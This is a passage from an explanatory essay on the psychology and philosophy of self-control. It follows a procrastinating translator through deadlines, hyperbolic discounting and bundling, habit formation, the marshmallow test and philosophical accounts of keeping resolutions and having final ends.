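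These results are no longer reliable. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and found that the deadlines barely affected performance. In August 2026, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, analyzed files that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 people exactly matched another person's number of corrections on all three documents. People who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the others. The three concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated the data.

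The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) accepted that the data contained serious anomalies and said he could not explain them from his records or memory. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* points out that the retraction does not establish who altered the data, if anyone did.

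Hyndman and Bisin's results support part of the original claim. When they let people set their own deadlines, about nine in ten did so, and they spread them over the three weeks. So people want deadlines, but the evidence that deadlines help is much weaker. In another experiment they describe, students could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. Over 60 per cent of those without weekly targets succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had to meet weekly targets. A missed deadline can end a project that someone would otherwise have finished late. Since the translator's book has no natural deadline, she should probably be careful about setting one with a heavy penalty.

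### Avoidance and attention

Ulysses' crew had an easier voyage than he did because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens. People likewise avoid temptation when they keep no chocolate in the house or take only a little cash to the shops. The translator could work in a library and leave her phone at home, so that she doesn't hear about dinner until her friends have finished eating. Unlike a side bet, this doesn't require her to estimate how strong her desire will be. Avoidance may also go together with other kinds of foresight. In the smoking study by Giné and colleagues, 66 per cent of the people who signed the contract said they already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51 per cent of those who declined it.

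People who can't avoid a temptation can still direct their attention elsewhere. The psychologist Walter Mischel studied this at a nursery school at Stanford from the late 1960s. An experimenter showed a child two treats and left the room. The child could wait for the experimenter to return and get the better treat, or ring a bell at any time and get the other. In an experiment with 32 children that Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen published in 1970, children waited about eleven minutes on average when both treats were out of sight, but only about one minute when both were in front of them. Mischel later found that children could wait a long time with the treats in view if he suggested something fun to think about. Thinking of the treats in a less appetising way, such as imagining pretzels as little brown logs, also helped.

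The children who waited longest had therefore often found a way to weaken their desire for the treat, rather than staring at it and overpowering the desire. Starting on a difficult paragraph at ten to seven may likewise help the translator more than sitting and thinking about how much she ought to stay in.

It seems harder to weaken a desire by dwelling on the harm it leads to. Giné and colleagues gave another group of smokers wallet-sized cards with pictures of things like a blackened lung. The cards had no significant effect on quitting. A year later, 40 per cent of the smokers said they remembered the cards and knew where they were, and 6 per cent said they used them.

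### Habit

A habit removes the need to choose each time. If the translator sits down at her desk every evening after washing up, the washing up may eventually prompt her to start work before she has compared the evening's options. Her desire to work would then be one of Hume's calm passions.

Habits take time to form. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues reported on 96 volunteers who each tried to repeat a new action every day, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. Among those whose progress the researchers could model, the action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, ranging from 18 days to a projected 254. Missing a single day made little difference. The translator therefore needs some other way to get herself to her desk for the first two months, while the habit is still forming.

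### Choosing for a whole series

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks the will works mainly through personal rules. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people can resist a temptation by treating today's choice as a choice about every similar occasion, which psychologists call bundling.

Bundling works because of the shape of the hyperbolic curve. Suppose the translator's friends invite her out every third evening. As before, an evening out is worth 50, a chapter is worth 100 two days later, and k is 1 per day. At seven o'clock on the first evening, she compares going out every time with working every time. She discounts each reward by its delay from that moment and adds up the results.

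| Evenings covered by the policy | Going out every time | Working every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| 6 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 90.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 | 102.0 | 119.9 |

Going out is still worth more to her if the policy covers five evenings, but working is worth more from six onwards, and the gap then keeps growing. Only tonight's dinner is close enough for her to value it above the chapter. By working tonight she gives up 50 for 33.3, a loss of 16.7. The next dinner is three days away, so she values it at only 12.5, while the chapter she could write instead would arrive in five days and is worth 16.7 to her. Working that evening therefore gains her about 4.2. The third evening adds about 4.0, the fourth 3.3, the fifth 2.8 and the sixth 2.4. These five gains add up to slightly more than the 16.7 she loses tonight.

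Bundling doesn't change which option an exponential discounter prefers. If d is her daily discount factor, her values for dinner and the chapter on an evening three days from now are both d³ times tonight's, those for the evening three days later are both d⁶ times tonight's, and so on. Adding up the series therefore multiplies both sides of tonight's comparison by the same number. With d at 0.6, tonight's dinner beats the chapter by 50 to 36, and six dinners beat six chapters by 63.8 to 45.9, which is the same ratio. With d at 0.8, she prefers working, whether she is choosing for tonight or for any number of evenings. If people become more patient when they choose for a whole series, this is some evidence that they don't discount exponentially.

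Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this in 2001. They offered students a smaller amount of money immediately or a larger amount a week later, and the students faced the same choice five times at weekly intervals. Students chose the larger amount more often when they had to decide for all five weeks at once. The increase was smaller when the experimenters left each choice free but suggested that this week's choice was a good guide to later ones. The researchers found similar effects with pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso reported in 2003 that rats, too, chose a larger, later reward more often when each choice settled a series of three. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so bundling seems to directly affect how rewards are valued, without any notion of a rule.

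But the experimenters bound the series together for the rats, and for the students who chose once for all five weeks. Nobody does this for the translator, so the smaller effect of the mere suggestion is probably a better guide to her case. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) offers further indirect support. Students who gave extra weight to the present procrastinated when they had a single task, but controlled themselves when the tasks repeated. A series of tasks would make a personal rule possible, though it might also help in other ways, such as by giving the students practice.

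### Why one lapse threatens the series

The translator would most like to go out tonight and start working from the next evening, an option the table leaves out. Over six evenings, this is worth 98.3 to her, compared with 81.7 for working every time and 81.6 for going out every time. In three days she will face a new series, and her best option will again be to go out once and start working afterwards.

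Ainslie argues that a person can't count on giving in today and starting fresh tomorrow. The blog post *On Defecting On Yourself* summarises his example of a sober alcoholic who would like one last binge today and a clean start tomorrow. Tomorrow he will be much the same person, with much the same excuse, so if he drinks today, he has less reason to believe that he will stop then. He has even less reason if he breaks a good run for no special reason. If he drinks despite the fresh start of a new year, he can hardly expect to do better on an ordinary day.

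The translator's figures show how large this loss of confidence must be to keep her in tonight. For simplicity, suppose that she will either work on all the later evenings or go out on all of them. In a series of twenty, working on the other nineteen is worth 34.6 more to her now than going out on them, while staying in tonight is worth 16.7 less than going out. She will therefore prefer to stay in if going out would lower her chance of working on the later evenings by about 50 percentage points or more, say from 80 per cent to 30. In a series of only six, working on the later evenings is worth barely 16.7 more in total than going out on them, so she would stay in only if going out tonight were practically certain to ruin the rest.

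A personal rule gets its strength from the translator's expectation that she will keep it, and a lapse weakens that expectation. The next evening, she is less confident that staying in will lead to a long run of chapters, so she has less reason to turn down dinner. A second lapse becomes more likely, and it would lower her confidence further. Habits are less fragile, since Lally's volunteers could miss a day without much harm. A translator who has never kept a rule therefore gets little help from making one. She may do better to start with a rule she is almost certain to keep, such as working for half an hour before going out, and build up a record.

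She can also protect a rule by deciding in advance what counts as an exception. Levy observes that people who give in often still accept their resolution and merely exempt the present occasion. If the translator exempts "special occasions", she will find that most dinners are special. If she exempts only birthdays, going out on a birthday tells her nothing about what she will do on other evenings. A sharp line is easier to defend than a vague one, and this may be why many former drinkers find it easier to drink nothing than to drink moderately. (Sharp lines can also make people rigid.)

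Some people get through a long effort without thinking about the whole series. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes the author's brother, who runs by promising himself that he can stop at the next lamppost. When he gets there, he picks another, and he repeats this until he finishes the run. The author disliked the trick because it involves breaking one's word to oneself. But the brother breaks only his promises to stop, so his record still gives him good reason to expect that he will finish his runs.

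Self-help books often describe personal rules as deals between one's earlier and later selves. Thoma objects that the later self never agreed to anything. If a neighbour harvests your field while you are asleep, it would be nice to return the favour, but you don't owe it to her. And if the earlier and later selves are really the same person, she has changed her mind, which normally entitles people to drop a plan. This is a good objection to the idea that the translator owes her morning self an evening's work. It is weaker against Ainslie's account, in which she stays in because going out would lead her to expect to go out on future evenings too. That account leaves open whether staying in is rational.

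### Do successful people resist more?

Most of these methods work before the desire reaches full strength. If these early methods matter most, people who are good at keeping to their ends may spend less time than others resisting temptation.

In 2012, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues reported a study of 205 adults in Germany who carried phones that signalled several times a day for a week. At each signal, the participants said whether they were feeling a desire, whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and what they had done. They described 7,827 desires, most of which caused no trouble. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17 per cent of those they did. Resisting at the time therefore seems to work fairly well, though people may try hardest when they think they can succeed.

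The people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and they resisted their desires less often. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht found something similar in 2017 when they followed 159 students over a semester. Students who reported more temptations made less progress towards their goals, and the amount of effort they put into resisting made no detectable difference to that progress.

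These studies fit the idea that avoidance and habit matter more than willpower, but don't prove it. Some people may meet few temptations because they arrange their lives well, and others because parties bore them. The second group would also finish a lot of work, but the translator could not copy their tastes. Both studies also rely on what people said about themselves.

Mischel's experiments, known as the marshmallow test, once seemed to show that an early ability to resist temptation matters a great deal. In 1990, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer in the nursery later did better in American college entrance tests. Among children who had waited with the treats in view and no advice about what to think about, waiting time had a correlation of 0.42 with verbal scores and 0.57 with mathematical scores, which is high for a test that takes a few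 minutes. But these correlations came from just 35 children, many of whose parents worked or studied at Stanford.

In 2018, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan examined a larger and more varied group of 918 children, concentrating on those whose mothers had not completed college. Waiting at age four still predicted achievement at fifteen, but only about half as strongly as in the earlier work. When they controlled for family background, home life and the children's early abilities, about two thirds of the remaining association disappeared. Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed 702 people from the same study to age 26 and reported in 2024 that, after similar adjustments, waiting did not reliably predict their education, health or behaviour.

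Waiting may not even be a good measure of self-control. In 2013, Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin promised 28 children better art supplies before giving them the marshmallow test. Half got the supplies, and half got an apology. The children who got the supplies waited about twelve minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and the others waited about three. A child who has just seen an adult break a promise has a good reason to eat the marshmallow at once. The translator has broken her own promises every evening so far, so she has a similar reason to doubt that tonight's work will become a finished book.

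## Is it rational to keep a resolution against one's present judgement?

Suppose the translator resolves at breakfast to stay in, but by seven o'clock she thinks it would be better to go out. If she stays at her desk, she does what she now judges to be worse, which normally counts as a failure. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) illustrates the problem with another example. In the morning you resolve to have only one drink at a party, because you think heavy drinking is a bad idea given what matters to you. But you know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that if you do, you will regret it afterwards.

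An agent governs herself when her own standpoint guides her action. For Bratman, that standpoint consists mainly of her plans, policies and concerns. Suppose you plan to have only one drink at a party, but once there you judge it better to have more. If you stop at one, you seem to act against your standpoint at the time. If you carry on, you follow that standpoint but abandon your plan for the evening. Either way, you don't clearly govern yourself over time. Yet most people would call stopping at one drink a model of self-control.

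The puzzle arises only if your judgement really changes at the party, since otherwise drinking more would just be akrasia.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton argues that you should avoid reconsidering the resolution. Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* (2024) discusses Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to go for a run every day, starting on Saturday. When the alarm goes off, his bed is comfortable, he has had a tiring week, and he begins to wonder whether he wants to be an early-morning runner at all. If he thinks it over, he will probably stay in bed. Instead he simply thinks that he has resolved to run, and gets up.

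Holton thinks it is rational to keep a resolution against one's present judgement because temptation tends to corrupt judgement. Someone who expects to give in starts to think that giving in is worthwhile, since otherwise she would have to regard her own choice as stupid. People therefore do better if they are disposed not to reconsider their resolutions when tempted. Holton thinks weakness of will is being too ready to reconsider them. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he treats addiction as a partial exception, because addicts often break their resolutions while still judging that they ought to keep them.

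Dodd (2007), in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, points out that this makes weakness of will a normative matter. We can tell whether Homer is akratic just by comparing what he does with what he judges best, but to tell whether he is weak-willed, we have to decide whether he should have kept his resolution. If he has sprained his ankle, for example, he should reconsider.

It is less clear how a resolution keeps the question closed. Holton thinks Homer's resolution combines an intention to run with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that any further reasons Homer has for the second intention won't be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

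Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, finds something odd about Homer's state of mind. Homer made the resolution because he expected his judgement to change, so when he remembers the resolution, he can easily infer that his judgement probably has changed. It seems strange that he should be rational only while he doesn't think about this.

### Once the question is open

People at parties often do reconsider their resolutions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish keeping a resolution without reconsidering it from keeping it after reconsidering it and deciding that it would be rational to revise it. Holton defends only the first. According to Gold, Holton accepts that it is rational to change your mind once you have reopened the question.

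Suppose someone follows a moral rule because following it usually does the most good. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that if she becomes convinced that breaking it on this occasion would do more good, its usefulness on other occasions gives her no reason to follow it now. He called following it anyway "rule worship". By the same reasoning, a habit of keeping your resolutions may make your life go better, but that gives you no reason to refuse a drink at a party once you have concluded that it would be better to have it, even if you had resolved not to.

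In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) thought that a policy of having one glass of wine at dinner deserves the benefit of the doubt, but that a clear judgement in favour of a second glass would normally override it. Sticking to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". But if you know that you would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, this knowledge can undermine your present judgement, because planners normally identify with how they will see things later.

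He also suggested that the policy represents where you stand better than your preference for two glasses "just this once" does, because the policy organises your conduct over many evenings and the preference organises only the next few minutes. He later decided that this argument did not cover enough cases.

### Resolute choice and the toxin

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought resisting temptation could be justified by its benefits to the agent, even after she has reconsidered. McClennen's resolute chooser picks the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out. Gauthier held that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent, and count an action as rational if the best one leads to it.

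*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* explains Gauthier's argument with an example from Hume. Two farmers would each gain from helping the other with the harvest, but their crops ripen at different times. Once the first farmer has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone. The first farmer would have done better if he were someone who kept his promises to return help, because then his neighbour could have believed him.

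Gauthier's test compares how well you will do by keeping your word with how well you would have done if you had never given it. He applied the same test to resolutions. Suppose that without your resolution you would have stayed at home for fear of drinking too much. Even at the party, you prefer having one drink there to spending the evening at home. You are therefore better off keeping the resolution than you would have been without it, so by this test you should keep it.

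The test works less well on a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you in the morning, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. By the afternoon, then, you will have nothing to gain by drinking. But if you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

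By Gauthier's test, you should drink the toxin, because being a millionaire who is ill for a day is better than never having formed the intention and having no money. People who reason this way have a real advantage, since they can form the intention and get rich. Still, it is hard to believe that someone who already has the money should make herself ill for nothing. A good account of resolutions should explain why you should stop at one drink without also requiring you to drink the toxin.

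Johanna Thoma argues that resolute choice fails even at the party. The farmers want the same things throughout, so each has a fixed standard for judging ways of deliberating, but your preferences change. In the morning you think it best to deliberate in a way that will keep you to one drink, but at the party you would rather use one that lets you have several. Gauthier later pointed out that even while tempted, people usually want to resist similar temptations in future. But that doesn't help, because at the party you would most like a rule that allows an exception just this once. To rule this out, Gauthier needs you to care about treating similar cases alike, and you may not.

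McClennen argues that keeping a resolution leaves you better off from the point of view of every moment. In the morning, at the party and the next day, you prefer having one drink to staying at home. Thoma accepts this but denies that it settles what you should do at the party, where you can still have another drink and would now like that even better. You have no reason to stop at one unless you care about satisfying your past and future preferences.

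### A team of one

Bundling choices together, as described in the previous section, changes what the tempted person compares. Gold proposes that she instead change who she takes to be choosing. At seven o'clock, the translator can ask "What should I do over time, and what is my part in it now?", and the answer may be to stay in. Gold calls this team reasoning because it resembles how a footballer asks what the team should do and then plays her part.

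Reasoning as a member of a team made up of one's selves over time goes further than caring about one's future selves. Suppose an exam takes twenty evenings of study to pass. If tonight's self cares equally about all the others but expects them to study too little, she will conclude that studying tonight would be wasted. If she reasons as a member of the team, she starts from the best plan for the whole period, which may be to study on all twenty evenings, and she does her share.

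Gold compares the self who forms an intention to a football coach, who decides on the plan and tells everyone what to do. Later selves don't need to repeat the reasoning, which would be exhausting to do every evening. They only need to remember the plan and identify with the person whose plan it is. Some of them won't, and a sensible planner allows for this. If the translator thinks there is a good chance she will be in the wrong frame of mind on Fridays, she can make a plan that still works if she goes out on some of them. Remembering the plan may also make her more likely to keep to it, by reminding her that her life extends beyond this evening.

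Gold's account explains how someone can reopen the question and still rationally resist, but it does not show that giving in would be irrational. If the translator thinks of herself only as the person at the door at seven o'clock, going out is the best way to get what she wants. Gold accepts that reasoning about means cannot tell her which point of view to take, because her ends depend on which one she takes. If benefits to the larger unit settled that choice, we could ask why she should stop at her own life rather than identify with her family or all of humanity.

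Gold looks beyond decision theory to explain why an agent should take the point of view of her whole life. One option is Korsgaard's idea that our projects require us to think of ourselves as lasting agents. Another is Bratman's idea that planners have self-governance over time as an end.

### Acting together with oneself

Bratman also compares one person at different times to people who share an activity, such as two people painting a house together. Each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention to do so. They adjust to each other and make their detailed plans compatible. They know that each would probably give up if the other did, and they expect to succeed if both carry on. All of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman does not think the earlier self strikes a bargain with the later one, because the morning self won't be there in the evening to respond if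 the evening self breaks the deal.

Bratman finds similar connections within a single life. Suppose you decide before an interview how to answer a difficult question. You expect to still have that intention when the question comes, and to act on it then. At the interview, you see yourself as carrying out your earlier decision, and you fill in the details to fit it. You would not have made the plan if you had expected to drop it, and you are following it now only because you made it. The analogy is imperfect because your later self cannot influence your earlier one. Bratman compares this to building a cathedral over several generations, where later builders cannot influence earlier ones.

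He concludes that someone governs herself over time only if her plans connect her actions in this way and she also governs herself at each relevant moment. These connections can exist at different levels. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because of something she has learned still has her plan to become a lawyer, and it would have been stubborn of her to stay with criminal law.

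### The young man who wavers

Bratman's account also applies to people who are not tempted. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man during the German occupation of France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. Bratman supposes that the young man cannot compare the two values, so neither outweighs the other. The young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to go.

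Each of the young man's decisions follows from something he cares about, and he need not have misjudged anything. Unlike the translator, he may have no reason to expect his first judgement to return. So Holton's worry about corrupted judgement doesn't explain what might be wrong with switching. Bratman argues that the young man governs himself at each moment but has broken the connection between those moments. He may still have a broader plan, such as giving due weight to his loyalties, but he could have kept both that plan and his decision to stay. By switching, he governs himself over time less than he could have.

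The young man's values never determined whether he should stay or go. Any reason he has to stick with his first decision must therefore come partly from his having made it. Bratman still has to explain why a past decision should matter to the young man now.

### Wanting to govern oneself

Bratman looks for an end that would give a past decision this importance. He considers a simple liking for steadfastness, but thinks this might be no more than a love of mental tidiness. He also considers the wish not to waste earlier efforts. This wish can be sensible, but if you merely made a resolution this morning, you have put in no effort to waste.

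Bratman himself proposes that planners have the end of governing themselves over time, which they want at least partly for its own sake. This end favours keeping a resolution, because dropping one breaks a connection that self-governance over time requires. Bratman thinks this end is also worth having, unlike tidiness. Since people constantly face temptations, including the temptation to put things off, planners need something of this kind to keep their plans stable.

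This end is conditional. It applies when you are already carrying out a plan and your standpoint, *including this end*, would support keeping to it. Bratman calls the end reflexive because it belongs to the standpoint that determines whether it applies. If you simply wanted as much self-governance as possible, without this condition, you would have a reason never to take a nap.

Suppose that at the party your reasons for drinking more have a weight of 10 and your reasons for stopping have a weight of 7. If your wish to govern yourself over time would add 4 to the case for stopping, stopping would win by 11 to 10. This end therefore applies, and your standpoint now favours stopping. Since you judge your options in light of what matters to you, your judgement can change too, and you can then stop at one drink without acting against it.

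If the end would add only 2, drinking more would still outweigh stopping, by 10 to 9. Stopping would then go against your standpoint, so you could not govern yourself over time by stopping, and the end would not apply. Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh this one, and he closes by quoting Sartre's remark that sometimes "the prior project collapses into the past". When other ends do outweigh it, you may still govern yourself at the party as you abandon your plan, but not over time.

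Bratman thus preserves much of Smart's point. He says that a resolution can affect which option your concerns, taken together, favour. He does not say that you should keep it when they favour breaking it. In the young man's case, the support his resolution adds may not make staying better than going, because two options can remain incomparable even after one improves. But it does give him a consideration in favour of staying that he did not have before he decided.

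The same reasoning might seem to favour drinking the toxin, since you planned to do that too. Bratman replies that plans usually extend beyond the moment of action, to a time when the agent looks back. You will later be glad if you stop at one drink, but you will regret drinking the toxin. Drinking it would carry out your midnight intention but conflict with your attitude the next day, so it doesn't count as acting together with yourself over the whole period.

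### Why Ulysses does not govern himself

On this account, Ulysses manages himself successfully but does not govern himself over time, because that would require governing himself at the relevant times along the way. The most important of these is while the Sirens sing, when the ropes, rather than his own standpoint at that moment, determine what he does.

Precommitment and resolution therefore achieve different things, even when the outcome is the same. If the translator goes to a remote cottage and spends the evening wishing she could leave, she gets her pages done, but she does not govern herself at seven o'clock. A side bet seems different, because if she stays at home to avoid the fine, she acts on her own judgement of the options, although she changed them beforehand.

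### Does self-governance over time matter?

Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts that self-governance at a moment can help to explain why people should, for example, take the means to their ends, but doubts that self-governance over time can play a similar role. The young man's case gives some reason to share this doubt. It is hard to see what he has lost if he changes his mind once and then fights for the rest of the war. If he changes it every week, he will be little use to either his mother or the Free French, but we can criticise him for failing at both of the things he cares about without mentioning self-governance over time.

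Bratman could answer that people care about running their own lives, as well as about how well their projects go. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he argues that anyone capable of governing herself over time is under some rational pressure to have such self-governance as an end. Gold reads him as stopping short of calling this end a requirement. The difference matters for someone like Plato's democratic man, who would happily drop yesterday's plans for each new desire. Bratman may be able to tell him that he is missing something worthwhile, but it is harder to show that he is irrational.

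Thoma explains more simply why it can be rational to resist. Perhaps what you really care about doesn't change at the party, and your preference for more drinks merely fails to reflect it. You should then stop because stopping serves your ends, whether or not you made a resolution. If what you care about does change, Thoma thinks that reasoning about means cannot require you to stop. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. If you wanted to govern yourself over time all along, your judgement at the party left out something you cared about, and Bratman's reasoning corrects it.

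Thoma does allow that resolutions might have a special role when your underlying concerns permit either of two rankings. Suppose you could reasonably prefer one drink to several, or several to one, but could not reasonably prefer staying at home to having one drink. Switching between the two rankings might lead you to stay at home. Sticking to one of them would prevent this.

Chrisoula Andreou's work raises the difficulty that a temporary preference may be the better one. In an example that Thoma takes from Andreou, a woman who knows the facts decides in advance to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did, and it would be cruel to tell her that she is only being tempted.

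Andreou also argues that Bratman's main example of temptation is ambiguous. On one reading, the person who departs from her plan is not clearly giving in to temptation. On another, the case raises problems that Bratman's solution does not directly address. A rule against a second glass of wine could be ambiguous in the same way. If a second glass tonight would do no harm, someone who generally prefers to have one may be right to make an exception. If the harm comes only from a long series of exceptions, she is in much the same position as the self-torturer and has to explain why she should stop tonight in particular.

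She can't always tell from later regret which sort of case she is in. Schwenkler observes that people who are tempted are often confident that giving in will make them happy, and that they are sometimes right.

### Giving in without changing one's mind

Schwenkler argues that Holton and Bratman overlook a common way of giving in to temptation, where a person breaks a resolution without revising it. For example, someone decides to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He arrives at about nine, answers some emails, goes out for coffee and reads a chapter of a new book. He then writes two rough paragraphs, deletes one, consults a colleague and tidies his bibliography. With twenty minutes left, the paper is only a paragraph and a footnote longer.

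He never decided not to write. He told himself that each thing was just a short break, or would help with the paper, and some of them might have. He calls this "temptation to violation", and contrasts it with "temptation to indecision", where a person is tempted to change her mind. Temptation to violation is possible because most decisions leave open exactly what one must do to carry them out. Homer, too, might keep his resolution to run every day but tell himself that twice around the block counts.

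Schwenkler spends the morning as he does because he would rather not write, and he half knows it, which is why he avoids looking closely at the time. This differs from ordinary akrasia because he doesn't think, while he is doing it, that he ought to be doing something else. It also differs from an honest mistake about how long the work would take.

Holton's advice not to reconsider doesn't help Schwenkler, because he never reconsiders. Expecting regret doesn't help either, because he expects to finish. The wish to govern himself over time doesn't help as long as he believes he is following his plan. More specific rules, such as banning email, limiting his coffee break to ten minutes and checking his progress every hour, would help a little. But he could still spend the morning staring out of the window to "formulate his thoughts", and a rule strict enough to prevent every evasion might make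 him write worse. Schwenkler concludes that people also need what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which here includes the ability to see what they are really doing.

The translator may need this as soon as she starts staying in. She could keep her rule about going out for a month, turning down every invitation, and still spend the evenings sharpening pencils, comparing dictionaries and rereading the first chapter.

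## Must there be one end above all the others?

Suppose the translator stops sharpening pencils and works properly in the evenings. She still has a sick father and a choir, and her resolution to finish the book doesn't settle how much of her time they should get. If the book were her supreme end, she would visit her father only when a visit somehow helped the book. Few people would think this was better than neglecting the book to go out to dinner. But her supreme end could also be a good life that includes the book, her father and the choir. Philosophers who argue about whether people need a supreme end have often meant different things by the term.

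### Dominant and inclusive ends

Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, introduced the terms "dominant end" and "inclusive end". A dominant end is a single object, such as money, fame or science, to which everything else is a means. An inclusive end is an ordered set of ends. Someone forms one by noticing that some of her ends matter more to her than others, some take more to achieve, and some help or hinder one another, and then planning to achieve at least the most important as fully as she can.

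Hardie thinks Aristotle ran together two questions when he urged everyone to organise life around an aim: whether people plan their lives, and whether their plans put one aim above all others. Very few people have one ruling passion, such as Hardie's suggested examples of Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel. But almost everyone plans a little, because anyone can see that pursuing one thing too hard may mean losing another. Someone can even plan not to plan, by resolving to deal with problems only when they arise.

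Aristotle's word for the highest good is *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he takes the highest good to have three marks: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. The third mark suggests a dominant end. But Aristotle also says that happiness cannot be one good among others, because then adding even the smallest good would improve it. Hardie thinks this should have led Aristotle to an inclusive end, but that he instead chose philosophical contemplation and treated even statesmanship as a way of making room for it. Hardie objects that the best life can't consist in gaining one object and losing all the rest, because even philosophy isn't worth that loss.

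In *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1980, first published in 1974), J. L. Ackrill defended Aristotle by distinguishing two meanings of "for the sake of". A golfer buys a putter for the sake of playing golf, and she also putts for the sake of playing golf. Buying the putter is a means to the game, but putting is part of it. Similarly, someone can visit a friend both for the friend's sake and for the sake of a happy life, because such visits are part of that life. For Ackrill, happiness is the most final end because it includes all the others, which is why adding another good could not improve it.

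Hardie and Ackrill disagree about Aristotle's statement that, if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with "the best and most complete". Hardie takes the most complete virtue to be theoretical wisdom, and Ackrill takes it to be all the virtues together. Ackrill's reading suits the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but the last book plainly ranks contemplation highest. Ackrill thought that Aristotle never combined the contemplative life with the practical one successfully. Ackrill seems right about how an end can belong to a larger end, whatever Aristotle finally believed.

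Version (c) of the claim, that an agent needs one supreme end, is therefore ambiguous. If the supreme end is dominant, the claim is very strong. If it is inclusive, the translator's father, choir and book all belong to it, and she can't decide where to go on Thursday just by listing them. She also has to order them, but then she needs only what version (b) requires, a lasting order among her ends.

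A dominant end wouldn't free her from restraint either. Hardie points out that pursuing philosophy without limit could damage the conditions it needs, so a state might have to order an astronomer out of his observatory. Someone with a ruling passion must likewise restrain it when it would defeat its own purpose; a translator who lived only for her book, for example, would still have to stop and sleep.

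### Why have ends at all?

A "final end" in this debate is what we have been calling an end. In his 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt argued that having such ends is itself useful. We normally think an activity is useful because of the end it serves. But people also need something to do, and without ends no activity would have a point and they would be bored. Frankfurt thought boredom was a serious threat because a bored person's attention fades, and with it her sense of being an active self. In one of his examples, someone could do a great deal of good by pressing a button. He thought a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work.

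*The Paradox of the End* starts from a similar idea, that an end is valuable only because it gives direction to our efforts. It draws the awkward conclusion that we should both try to reach the end and try not to, since success would take the direction away. But the translator wanted the novel to exist in her language, and when she finishes, it does, though she may well feel flat that day. The paradox arises only for people who value nothing about their ends except the pursuit, and it is hard to see how such people could pursue their ends seriously.

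In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt added that if we wanted everything only for the sake of something else, our activity would always be preparation and would come to seem, in Aristotle's phrase, "empty and vain". Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replies that parents and musicians never finish what they do, and their lives needn't seem empty. He also doubts that anyone could live the way Frankfurt describes. A man may go to work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but eventually we reach something he wants for itself. If everyone has final ends, lacking them can't be what makes some lives empty.

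Moran has a more damaging objection. Someone can play tennis for its own sake and still play half-heartedly, or lose interest by the autumn. Two things she wants for their own sakes can also conflict. Holding a life together takes ends in a much stronger sense, lasting aims that shape the whole of it, and Frankfurt's argument doesn't show that anyone needs those. The translator, for example, had plenty of final ends all along, since she wanted the dinners with her friends for their own sake.

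Even important ends may not prevent boredom. *The Sense of an Ending* (2009), a blog post, reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that someone can have very important things to do and still not be interested in them, because interest is involuntary and pushes us towards new ends. The post suggests that we can be interested only in what we can complete. On this view, walking aimlessly is pleasant but not interesting, while philosophy is interesting because it contains problems to solve. If this is right, even a person with one inexhaustible end would need a steady supply of smaller ones.

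### Choosing an end for a reason

Schmidtz argues in *Choosing Ends* that someone without a lasting end can reason her way to one, even if reasoning can only find means to ends she already has. He imagines Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. She settles on surgery. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

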